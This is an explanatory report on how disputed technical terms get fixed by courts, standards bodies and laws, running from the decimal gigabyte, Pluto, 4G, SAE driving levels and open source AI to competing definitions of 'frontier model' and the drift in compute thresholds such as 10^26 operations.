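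Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the Northern District of California dismissed *Dinan v. SanDisk LLC* in 2020 for two reasons. The first was that the packaging could not deceive a reasonable buyer about how many bytes the drive held, because an asterisk beside the large "64 GB" on the front led to a line on the back defining 1 GB as 1,000,000,000 bytes. The plaintiffs answered that buyers don't know how many bytes their computer counts as a gigabyte, but the judge thought that complaint should be directed at computer manufacturers. She limited this part of her ruling to Dinan's own drive because nobody had shown her the other two packages.

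Her second reason covered all of SanDisk's products. It rested on the safe harbour rule. Under a 1999 decision of the California Supreme Court, judges may not use the unfair competition law to condemn conduct that the legislature permits. Later cases extended the rule to a second of the three laws, and Freeman applied it to the third.

The argument that the legislature permits the decimal gigabyte starts with federal law, which makes the metric system lawful in trade throughout the United States. Congress assigned the Secretary of Commerce to interpret that system for the country, and the Secretary delegated the job to NIST. NIST's published interpretation defines giga as 1,000,000,000 and rules out using it for 2^30. California's code provides that NIST's published definitions of units "shall govern" transactions in the state. A company that sells 64,000,000,000 bytes as 64 GB is therefore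 using a unit that California law permits, and buyers cannot win by showing that they expected a different one.

The plaintiffs objected that NIST's standards are voluntary. Freeman agreed that a voluntary standard is not binding by itself, but a statute can adopt one by reference, as California's had. The safe harbour also protects conduct that the law clearly permits, even if the law does not require it. The plaintiffs also produced an online NIST glossary with no definition for "gigabyte". Freeman gave it little weight compared with the formal notice that NIST had published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

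In *John Dinan v. Sandisk LLC* (2021), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal. They rejected the consumer-law claims on the safe harbour alone, without discussing whether the packaging would have misled anyone. The contract claim failed partly because the buyers acknowledged that the packaging defined a gigabyte as one billion bytes. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, but it shows how a California court is likely to treat similar cases.

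In 2006, a court refused to apply the safe harbour to Creative Labs, an MP3 player maker accused of using both meanings in its advertising. Dinan also does not oblige memory makers to change. NIST's guide rules out their use of giga, but a customer who buys a 16 GB module has little reason to sue, because it holds 17.2 × 10^9 bytes, which is more than 16 GB in the decimal sense.

The new words had very little effect on the ruling, and SanDisk would probably have won even if nobody had coined "gibibyte". The judges noted that "gibi" exists for the binary value, but the argument depends on the meaning of "giga", which came from the SI. NIST's notice in the Federal Register dates from July 1998, six months before the IEC published its prefixes.

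### Why adoption was uneven

The wish to make products look bigger is a popular explanation for why disk makers count in decimal and memory makers in binary, but it is at best a partial one. A commenter on John D. Cook's blog post *Kibi, mebi, gibi* (2010) recalled that engineers at Dell in the late 1980s called 1,000,000 bytes a "marketing megabyte". A message from a developers' mailing list, quoted in Wilms (2008), *Ubuntu Policy*, also credits marketing departments with the industry's move to powers of ten. Self-interest may well explain why disk makers never considered switching to binary, but not why they started with decimal, which IBM used in 1956, long before anyone sold disks to the public. It also doesn't explain why memory makers still label a module 16 GB when under SI rules they could call it 17.2 GB.

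The difficulty of changing software better explains the cases of Windows and the exempted Linux tools, where old scripts and users' habits depend on the old numbers. Still, Apple managed to change its display in a single release. Apple had the advantage of selling both the computer and the operating system, so it was responsible for both the number on the box and the number on the screen. Microsoft mostly sells software for other companies' machines, and customers who think they are missing 69 GB tend to blame the disk maker, as the lawsuits show.

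Another commenter on Cook's post objected to the sound of the words, asking who would not be embarrassed to say that a laptop had "four gibs" of memory. A third replied that people could go on saying "gigs". Embarrassment may have kept the new words out of conversation, where a 7% difference rarely matters. But it doesn't explain why manufacturers kept the old units on labels and screens, where they only had to print an extra i, and engineers have got used to uglier words than "gibibyte".

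Context probably explains more than any of these. A memory module almost always holds a power of two or a small multiple of one, so an engineer who reads "512 MB" on it knows that it means 512 × 2^20 bytes, and "MiB" would add nothing. The pattern of adoption fits this explanation well, since the new words are most common where context doesn't show which unit is meant, as in kernel messages about disks, encryption limits, astronomy data that a program has to read, and papers that compare file sizes with memory sizes. The exception is the owner of a new disk, who has no way of knowing that the box and the screen use different units.

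That confusion could continue because nobody had the power to end it, or a strong enough reason to. The standards bodies could not force anyone to use the new words, and the lawsuits were only against the disk and flash-card makers, who were already using the approved meaning. The settlements made them print a definition on the box but did not change the software that displayed the other number.

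The binary prefixes have been only partly adopted, although their definitions have been settled since 1999 and nobody has seriously proposed changing them. Anyone who needs to state a power of two exactly can now use an unambiguous word such as "gibibyte". Most people did not need such a word and went on using "gigabyte" for both the decimal and the binary quantity.

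## What happened when other bodies fixed a disputed term by decision?

The kilobyte is only one case, so it is weak evidence of what a standards body can do about a disputed term. Four other bodies have also tried to settle what a term means: the International Astronomical Union with "planet", the International Telecommunication Union with "4G", SAE International with the levels of driving automation, and the Open Source Initiative with "open source AI". The cases differ in whether people accepted the body's authority, whether an outsider could check if something met the definition, whether anyone gained from using the term more loosely, and whether a law adopted the definition.

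### Planet

Astronomers had no formal definition of a planet until 2006. From 1992 they found many bodies beyond Neptune that resembled Pluto, and in 2003 they found one, later named Eris, that seemed to be larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, Eris had as good a claim to be one. According to IMCCE's *Planet*, an encyclopedia entry from a French astronomical institute, one camp wanted a physical definition that would count any body made round enough by its own gravity, while the other cared about how a body affects its surroundings.

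The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the worldwide association of astronomers, had been responsible for naming planets and moons since 1919. Its authority rested on custom. Before the vote on the definition of a planet, its president acknowledged that no national or international law could enforce its decisions (Ekers, 2006, *IAU Planet Definition Committee*).

On 16 August 2006 the IAU (2006) published a draft definition that followed the physical camp and would have given the Solar System twelve planets, including Pluto. Eight days later its members in Prague passed a different one. It requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass for gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". A body that meets the first two conditions but not the third, and is not a moon, is a dwarf planet. Pluto became a dwarf planet because it shares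 its region with many other objects.

Members were divided on the details, according to the results the IAU (2006) published the same day. The definition passed by such a large majority that nobody counted the votes. A companion resolution on "classical planets", which would have allowed Pluto to count as another kind of planet, got 91 votes and clearly failed. Members made Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions, then rejected a name for that class by 186 to 183. About 400 of the more than 2,500 astronomers at the meeting voted.

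Within days some 300 scientists signed a petition saying that they would not use the definition. The organisers included Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto. Critics complained about the turnout, and said that "cleared" had no numerical threshold and that Earth and Jupiter both have asteroids near their orbits. Many planetary scientists also study geology and weather, and a body's neighbours hardly matter to that work. Defenders usually reply that the gap between the eight planets and everything else is so large that any sensible threshold gives the same answer. In 2015 the astronomer Jean-Luc Margot proposed a test based on a body's mass and orbit, which all eight planets passed easily and the dwarf planets failed by a wide margin.

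In practice nobody needs to apply the vague condition, because a footnote to the resolution lists the eight planets by name. The definition covers only the solar system, which leaves out the thousands of planets around other stars. In 2006 the IAU had a dozen candidates on its watchlist and expected to announce more dwarf planets "in the coming months and years", but it has added only two, Makemake and Haumea, both in 2008.

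Most schoolbooks and museums now list eight planets, while some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet in their papers. The disagreement does little harm because everyone knows which object they mean. No law depended on the answer either, and Arizona's legislature was still able to make Pluto the official state planet in 2024.

### 4G

Mobile phone companies describe their networks by generation, and "4G" is the fourth. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide technical requirements for each generation. It called its fourth-generation project IMT-Advanced. The industry accepted the ITU's role, at least at first. In GlobeNewswire's *IMT Advanced or 4G Technologies Under ITU Consideration* (2009), an industry group's spokesman called the ITU's radio section the "recognized organization" for the official definition of 4G.

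The requirements were exact. Under ITU's *Requirements related to technical performance for IMT-Advanced radio interface(s)* (2008), a network had to be able to use channels up to 40 MHz wide and reach a theoretical peak of 15 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth when sending data to a phone. Multiplied together, these give 600 megabits per second. Data had to cross the radio link in under 10 milliseconds on an unloaded network, and the connection had to work on a train at 350 km/h. A companion report set out how evaluators should test all this. (Popular accounts often give the requirement as 1 gigabit per second for a slow-moving user, but the ITU listed that figure as a target for research.)

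The ITU had precisely defined IMT-Advanced, a name unfamiliar to customers. The term "4G" does not appear in the IMT-Advanced requirements, and the ITU tied that popular label to its definition mainly through publicity. On 21 October 2010 the ITU (2010) announced that it had assessed six proposals, which their backers had merged into two technologies, LTE-Advanced and WirelessMAN-Advanced, and that both qualified as "true 4G technologies". Neither was on sale, and the detailed specifications were not due until early 2012.

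American carriers were already marketing their networks as 4G. Verizon was about to open one using LTE, the forerunner of LTE-Advanced. According to eWeek's *LTE-Advanced is a 4G Technology, ITU Says*, Verizon promoted it as "the most advanced 4G network in the world" and expected download speeds of up to 12 megabits per second. That is far below the ITU's 600, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because Verizon's is a real-world estimate and the ITU's is a theoretical peak. T-Mobile even applied the label to HSPA+, an upgraded form of 3G. IT World Canada's *ITU softens on the definition of 4G mobile* reported that Canadian carriers with HSPA+ networks usually called them 3G or 3G+.

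IEEE 802, the standards committee that had developed WirelessMAN-Advanced, also wrote to the ITU, in a letter of 1 December 2010 titled *ITU's use of the term "4G" with respect to IMT-Advanced*. The committee thanked the ITU for approving its technology but complained that a narrow official meaning of "4G" contradicted the way companies, governments and the IEEE's own publications had been using the term for existing technologies. It added that the ITU's own working party had earlier decided to recommend against using "4G" at all, to avoid this kind of trouble.

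Five days later, the ITU (2010) gave way in a press release about the opening of a seminar. It still considered IMT-Advanced to be 4G, but recognised that the term 4G, "while undefined, may also be applied to" LTE, WiMAX and improved 3G systems that performed substantially better than the first 3G systems. The ITU had used the phrase "true 4G" 46 days earlier. IT World Canada compared the agency to a substitute teacher who had caved in.

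The ITU gave up only its claim to the term "4G". It did not lower any requirement, and engineers could still rely on "IMT-Advanced" to mean what it had meant before. The carriers gained the most, because they could advertise a new generation without waiting for the equipment. In January 2011 AT&T began calling its own HSPA+ network 4G. AT&T sat on the board of 4G Americas, a trade group that had maintained on its website that a technology should be verified against agreed requirements before anyone called it 4G.

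### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, publishes the closest existing parallel to an AI capability level. Its standard J3016 sorts driving systems into six levels by how driving is divided between a person and the machine. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

It relies mainly on three ideas. The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment job of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The "fallback" is what has to happen when the system fails or reaches its limits, such as a person taking the wheel or the car pulling over. The "operational design domain" is the conditions the maker designed the system for, such as motorways in dry weather.

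| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who watches the road | Who handles the fallback | Limited to certain conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings or brief emergency action at most | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | The whole driving task | System | A person, when the system asks | Yes |
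| 4 | The whole driving task | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | The whole driving task | System | System | No |

A level of driving automation applies to a feature, not to a whole car. One vehicle can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 4 parking feature. The levels are also not meant as a ranking. Airport shuttles on fenced-off tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

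The distinctions between levels can be fine. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible, described a driverless taxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If an employee at the control centre steers it around with a joystick, the system is Level 3. If the employee only sends instructions and the taxi drives itself around, the system is Level 4.

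But SAE International states that levels "are assigned, rather than measured", because no complete set of tests could verify one. The level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. An outsider needs to know the design to argue that a manufacturer has picked the wrong level, as with the taxi.

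J3016 imposes no requirements, and SAE International warns against calling a feature unsafe just because it doesn't meet the definition of a level. But regulators use J3016's levels to decide which rules apply. The California Code of Regulations defines an autonomous vehicle as one that meets Levels 3, 4 or 5, and the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* prohibits operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on the state's public roads except as its rules permit. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, uses the same boundary in its crash reporting order to separate automated driving systems from Level 2 driver assistance.

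California's rules once cited only the September 2016 edition of J3016. They now cite the April 2021 edition "as may be revised", so a committee of engineers could in principle change which cars need a permit. Manufacturers also choose their own levels, and one that wants to avoid the permit system has an obvious reason to call its product Level 2. The California DMV (2026) addressed this in a January draft, which proposed that it could use any relevant information, including demonstrations and reports from other agencies, to decide whether a vehicle falls within Levels 3 to 5.

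#### Level 2+

Many companies now sell "Level 2+" systems, which typically steer and control speed, sometimes with the driver's hands off the wheel, but still need the driver to pay attention. J3016 has no such level and rules out fractions like 2.5. Wendling said in 2021, "There are no in-betweens!" She accepted that marketers would play games with names, but expected legal liability and complaints from competitors to keep companies from selling Level 2 systems as Level 3.

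She may have been right about that, but companies kept using the plus signs. Five years later the announcement for *Regulation, Risk, and the Rise of L2++* (2026), an episode of SAE International's podcast, listed Nvidia, Mobileye, Qualcomm, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz among the companies using "L2+" or "L2++". It also raised the possibility that worries about liability were slowing the move to Level 3, which is plausible. A company that sells a Level 3 feature is telling customers that the car does the driving, while at Level 2 the driver remains in charge. "Level 2+" sounds more advanced but still leaves the driver in charge. It is a milder abuse than the carriers' use of 4G, because the label correctly places the car at Level 2.

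Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how people use the levels through a small workshop with seven European experts and a selection of documents. Manufacturers use the levels in publicity, but the owner's manuals they examined for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, give only brand names. Policymakers explain automation to the public in levels but tend to refer to specific features when they write detailed rules. People also treat the levels as a ranking despite what the standard says, which is unsurprising because they are numbered from 0 to 5.

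Kim and colleagues also cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market. Product names and press coverage probably contributed more to that belief than J3016 did. Wendling defended J3016 as an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public", but its guiding principles include being useful in law, media and public discourse.

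SAE International issued the standard in January 2014 and revised it in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021. Revisions have slowed since then. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project page for *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* at DIN, the German standards institute, but ISO's 2021 document of the same title is still the published international edition.

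### Open source AI

In software, "open source" means that anyone may read, use, change and share a program's source code, the text programmers write. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the best-known definition and approves licences that meet it. Its authority comes from long acceptance by programmers. It tried to register "open source" as a trademark and failed, so it cannot stop a company from using the words.

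AI models don't fit the software definition well. A developer can publish a model's parameters, which lets other people run and adjust it, while keeping the training data and code private. A programmer can learn little from the parameters about how the developer made the model.

The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. The definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply the parameters, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer may withhold training data that it cannot lawfully share.

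This compromise drew objections from two sides. Some free-software advocates thought that a system without its data could not count as open, because nobody could really reproduce it. Meta objected that the definition was too strict, and told reporters that no single definition of open source AI existed. It had been promoting its Llama models as open source, and Mark Zuckerberg had published an essay that July titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". But Llama's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out to ask Meta for permission, and it banned some uses. Meta also did not publish the training data or describe it in the detail the OSI wanted.

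An outsider can quickly check whether a model meets much of the OSI's definition. A licence with a limit on users fails, and so does a release without training code. Whether the data is described in enough detail is a matter of judgement, and testing it properly would mean training a second model, which few people could afford. When the OSI released the definition, its reviewers considered that a handful of models passed, including Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups. They considered that Llama 2 and several other well-known commercial models did not.

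Usage since then has been mixed. More developers now say "open-weight" for a model whose parameters anyone can download (weights are most of a model's parameters). OpenAI used the term for the gpt-oss models it released in August 2025, even though "oss" is the usual abbreviation for open source software. Many companies and journalists still call such models open source. The two terms now coexist somewhat like "kilobyte" and "kibibyte", although no committee had to invent "open-weight".

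The European Union's AI Act, which became law a few months before the OSI finished, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties under its own test. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the developer must publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that restrict users above a certain scale, a kind of restriction Meta had included in its licence. The Act's licence requirements are therefore in line with the OSI's, but it does not require training code or the OSI's detailed account of the data.

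### The cases side by side

| Term and body | Did the body have recognised authority? | Could anyone check the definition? | Who gained from a looser use? | Did any law adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet (IAU, 2006) | Yes, by custom among astronomers, though many planetary scientists rejected this decision | Yes in the Solar System, from a list of names; "cleared" has no number | Nobody commercially | No |
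| 4G (ITU, 2010) | Yes for the technology, much less for the word | Yes for IMT-Advanced, through published tests | Carriers with older networks | No known law |
| Driving levels (SAE, from 2014) | Yes, among engineers and regulators | Only partly, because the level depends on design intent | Sellers of Level 2 systems | Yes, in California's rules and federal crash reporting |
| Open source AI (OSI, 2024) | Yes for software, disputed for AI | Mostly, apart from the description of the data | Developers with restrictive licences or private data | No; the EU wrote its own test |
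| Binary prefixes (IEC, 1999) | Yes | Yes, by counting bytes | Memory and software makers, who avoided relabelling | The decimal "giga" in California, but not the new words |

Formal authority seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The ITU had governments as members and a full programme of tests, but it backed down on 4G in under seven weeks. Carriers had already spent money advertising 4G. The IAU had no legal power, a modest turnout and a vague criterion, yet most of the world now counts eight planets. No company was using the word "planet" to sell a product, and teachers and publishers wanted a single answer and didn't much mind which.

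Exact definitions did not help the ITU either. Tests could have shown that HSPA+ fell short of IMT-Advanced, but T-Mobile had never claimed that it met those requirements. Sellers can decline to adopt a definition even when tests can settle whether their products meet it.

Laws gave some of the terms more force. California's rules impose duties on manufacturers starting at Level 3 driving automation, and in the *Dinan* case a state law that adopted the federal meaning of "giga" protected a flash-drive maker. The California threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below Level 3, where labels such as "Level 2+" appeared. Five cases picked for comparison cannot prove that the law caused this, since liability for crashes would push companies the same way without any permit rule.

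Timing may also matter. J3016 was four years old when California's deployment rules took effect in April 2018, so the regulator could cite its definition. European legislators, however, needed a definition of open source AI before the OSI had one.

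## What does "frontier model" mean, and which models does each definition cover?

American lawmakers who wanted to regulate frontier models had no standards body's definition to adopt, so they wrote their own. Companies and researchers had already written several. Some of these definitions compare a model with its rivals, and others set a minimum amount of training compute. They often differ on which models count as frontier models.

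### Comparing a model with its rivals

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by membership fees from AI companies, works on the safety of advanced models. The Forum's *Our mission* broadly defines "frontier AI" as the state-of-the-art general-purpose models, a set that will change over time. Its membership rule is stricter, and counts a model as frontier only if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or assessments of high-risk abilities.

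The 12-month delay makes this definition broader than it first appears. If one company releases a model in June 2026 and a rival releases a better one in July, the June model keeps its frontier status until July 2027, when the better one will have been in wide use for a year. A new model that trails today's leaders also qualifies if it beats everything that was in wide use a year ago. The Forum chose a broad rule to bring in more companies that could contribute to its work.

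The Forum's rule leaves a lot to judgement. It doesn't specify on how many benchmarks a model has to beat the older ones, so it's unclear whether a model counts if it beats them all at programming but loses to one of them at biology. Companies also keep some of their best models for internal use. Such a model could count as frontier, but other models aren't compared with it until the company deploys it widely.

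At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed safety commitments that defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The definition has no time limit or numerical threshold. Read literally, it would exclude a model that falls just short of the best. Most of the signatories did not have the leading model, so they presumably read it more loosely. A 2026 paper on auditing AI developers sets an explicit margin, counting models no more than a year behind the best.

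Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, defines frontier models by training compute rather than performance. Its *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten on this measure when it was released, so later releases don't change its status. An older version of the page counted only the top five. Anyone comparing the number of frontier models in the two versions could mistake the change in definition for growth in the industry.

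### A fixed number, copied from state to state

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, regardless of how it compares with other models. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a model that only forecasts the weather would not count, however large it was.

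Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a basic report on each frontier model when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's 10^26 threshold had already appeared in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

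New York began with a more complicated definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute at average American cloud prices. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one, often on the larger one's output. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

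The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. The new text, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word, without the cost condition or the distillation clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final act follows California on which models it covers.

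The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has the same threshold, revenue limit and three conditions for a foundation model. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It and New York's act both take effect on 1 January 2027.

Three states thus reached a shared definition in a little over nine months by copying, without a standards body. The metrologists and the IEC took nearly four years to go from a first recommendation to publishing the word "kibibyte". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the result as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as the rest of the country. The states agree less on what a frontier developer must do. California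 allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while the other two allow 72 hours. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

Copying a definition is fast because nobody has to negotiate, and companies prefer one definition to three. But each legislature controls only its own text. If California raised its threshold, the others would stay at 10^26 until they acted too. The copies also share the original's gaps, and New York gave up a clause that would have filled one of them.

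### Modified and distilled models

Developers usually keep training a model after the first run. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material, and they use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and trains it to favour the kind that score well. All three state laws add the compute for this later work to that of the original run. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has reached 1.1 × 10^26, so its model is a frontier model.

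The rule is harder to apply when one company builds on another's work. If a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^23 of its own, the modified model took well over 10^26 operations in total. But in California and New York a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the start-up seems to have no duties.

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes its parameters, and a second company trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. On one reading, the result is a frontier model at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it.

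Illinois worded its definition of a developer a little differently, and a draft from its General Assembly could have settled part of this. Under the draft, a model's original developer did not count as the developer of versions that unaffiliated people made from it, and those people were frontier developers if they met the requirements themselves. The enrolled act's definitions omit both rules.

SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

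Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger one, is a bigger gap. The student can gain much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. Under the three state laws, only the student's own training seems to count, because the operations that went into the larger model are neither part of the student's original training run nor a later modification of it.

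New York's original act covered a student model if its final training run cost more than $5 million in compute and the larger model met the main definition. The clause did not cover a model distilled from a student, because the larger model had to exceed 10^26 operations itself. The act also described distillation as producing a model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so lawyers could have argued over how similar the capabilities had to be.

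### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act doesn't use the term "frontier model". Its closest equivalent is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model falls in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

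A developer whose model passes the 10^25 threshold must notify the European Commission, but it can argue against the presumption that the model poses systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such risks, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users.

The European rules also go further in counting compute. The total includes compute used to generate artificial training data, as well as the original training and the fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rough limit for companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes responsible for the modified version as a new model if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The American state definitions include no such fraction.

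### Three invented models

The differences are easier to see with examples. Imagine that it is December 2026 and that three models are on the market.

Oak's developer used 3 × 10^26 operations and spent more than $100 million to build it, then released it in September 2025. A rival released a better model the following month, and that model has been in wide use ever since.

Hazel is a small model, released in November 2026, that matches the best public models on most benchmarks. Its developer distilled it from a much larger model that cost over $100 million and took 4 × 10^26 operations. Hazel took only 5 × 10^24 operations, including those used to generate its training data, and its final training run cost $8 million.

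Birch is a mid-sized model that its developer trained from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations and released in October 2026, but it performs only about as well as the best models of mid-2025.

| Definition | Oak (large, overtaken) | Hazel (small, distilled) | Birch (mid-sized, recent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Probably | No |
| Auditing paper, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
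| Epoch AI, top ten at release | Yes | No | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes | No | No |
| New York's original act | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Presumed | Only if the Commission designates it | Presumed |

No definition in the table clearly covers all three models. The state laws cover Oak, which other companies' models surpassed more than a year ago, but not Hazel, which is about as good as any model a customer can buy. The Forum's definition covers Hazel but not Oak. Neither the state laws nor the Forum's definition covers Birch, but in Europe its developer has to notify the Commission and, if it wants to avoid the extra duties, argue that they shouldn't apply.

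Hazel is a plausible example. When Epoch AI listed the models that had probably passed 10^25 operations, it left out o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning models, because their size suggested they were below that level. Training with more compute doesn't always make a model more capable. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used more data in its initial training than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

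### How many models pass the numbers

Epoch's figures already show coverage drift, in which a definition's wording stays the same but the models it covers change. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a page from when the executive order was still in force, counted only a few such models and none believed to be above 10^26. Developers then announced about two models a month above 10^25 during 2024. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 and could not rule out another 22.

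The number of models covered by the European threshold had therefore grown from one to more than thirty in just over two years. Epoch's list ranged from Grok-3, trained with 4.6 × 10^26 operations, down to Inflection-2, a 2023 model trained with almost exactly 10^25. Few people would have called Inflection-2 a frontier model by then.

The American threshold is following the same course a few years later. Biden's order set it at 10^26 in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. Sixteen months later xAI released Grok-3, the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models would pass it in later years.

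| Date | Models above 10^26 operations | Range between Epoch's low and high scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 (Grok-3) | |
| 2026 | 10 (projected) | |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 (projected) | About 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 (projected) | |
| 2030 | 235 (projected) | 61 to 528 |

Epoch made the projections in May 2025 by extending trends in spending, chip performance, the length of training runs and the number of new models. In its low scenario, investment in the largest training runs levels off. In its high scenario, the largest run uses about $1 trillion of hardware by 2030. The range is wide, but dozens of models are above the line even in the low scenario. In the median projection, about 30 models meet the definition around the time the New York and Illinois acts take effect, up from one known model in early 2025.

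The projections probably understate the number of separate products. Epoch counts only notable models, and it counts a model and its later versions once if they come from the same initial training run, so the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models are one entry. A regulator that asked for a report on every substantially modified version would receive more reports than the projections suggest.

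Raising the threshold once would not help for long. Epoch AI expected models above 10^27 operations to appear about a year after the first ones above 10^26, and more than 100 of them by 2030. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months. To keep the same distance from the largest models, a threshold of 10^26 in 2025 would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 by 2027.

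That trend may not hold. Another summary by Epoch AI, which lists survey data from July 2026, still gives Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and a year of fivefold growth would have taken the record to about 2.5 × 10^27. Either developers have done larger runs without revealing enough for Epoch to estimate them, or the largest runs have stopped growing so quickly. In either case, smaller companies can reach 10^26, so the number of models above it would keep rising for a while.

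New York's original cost condition would have offset a little of the drift. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a model would eventually need more than 10^26 operations to reach the cost limit. But Epoch projects that performance per dollar will rise by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, much more slowly than training compute.

The opposite problem is that models below the threshold get better, because engineers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 in 2027. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models and misses increasingly capable ones.

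### Checking a number and checking a rank

Lawmakers still have good reasons to use a compute threshold. A developer can estimate its compute before training, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. California's act requires an annual review of the definition, which must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will qualify, how complicated it is to decide who qualifies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

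California's current definition does well on the first two points and less well on the third. A buyer can check a disk's capacity by counting the bytes, but nobody can check a finished model's training compute that way, because its parameters don't record how many operations went into them. Outsiders have to estimate the number from hardware, training time, stated costs or benchmark scores. Epoch tested its benchmark-based method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so an outsider could not be sure whether the model passed California's threshold.

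The compute threshold is also less exact than it looks, because the laws count every integer or floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision (the number of bits the chip uses for each value). Epoch gives the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit values and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit values. A developer that switched to 8-bit values could reach the threshold in half the time with the same chips, without necessarily producing a better model.

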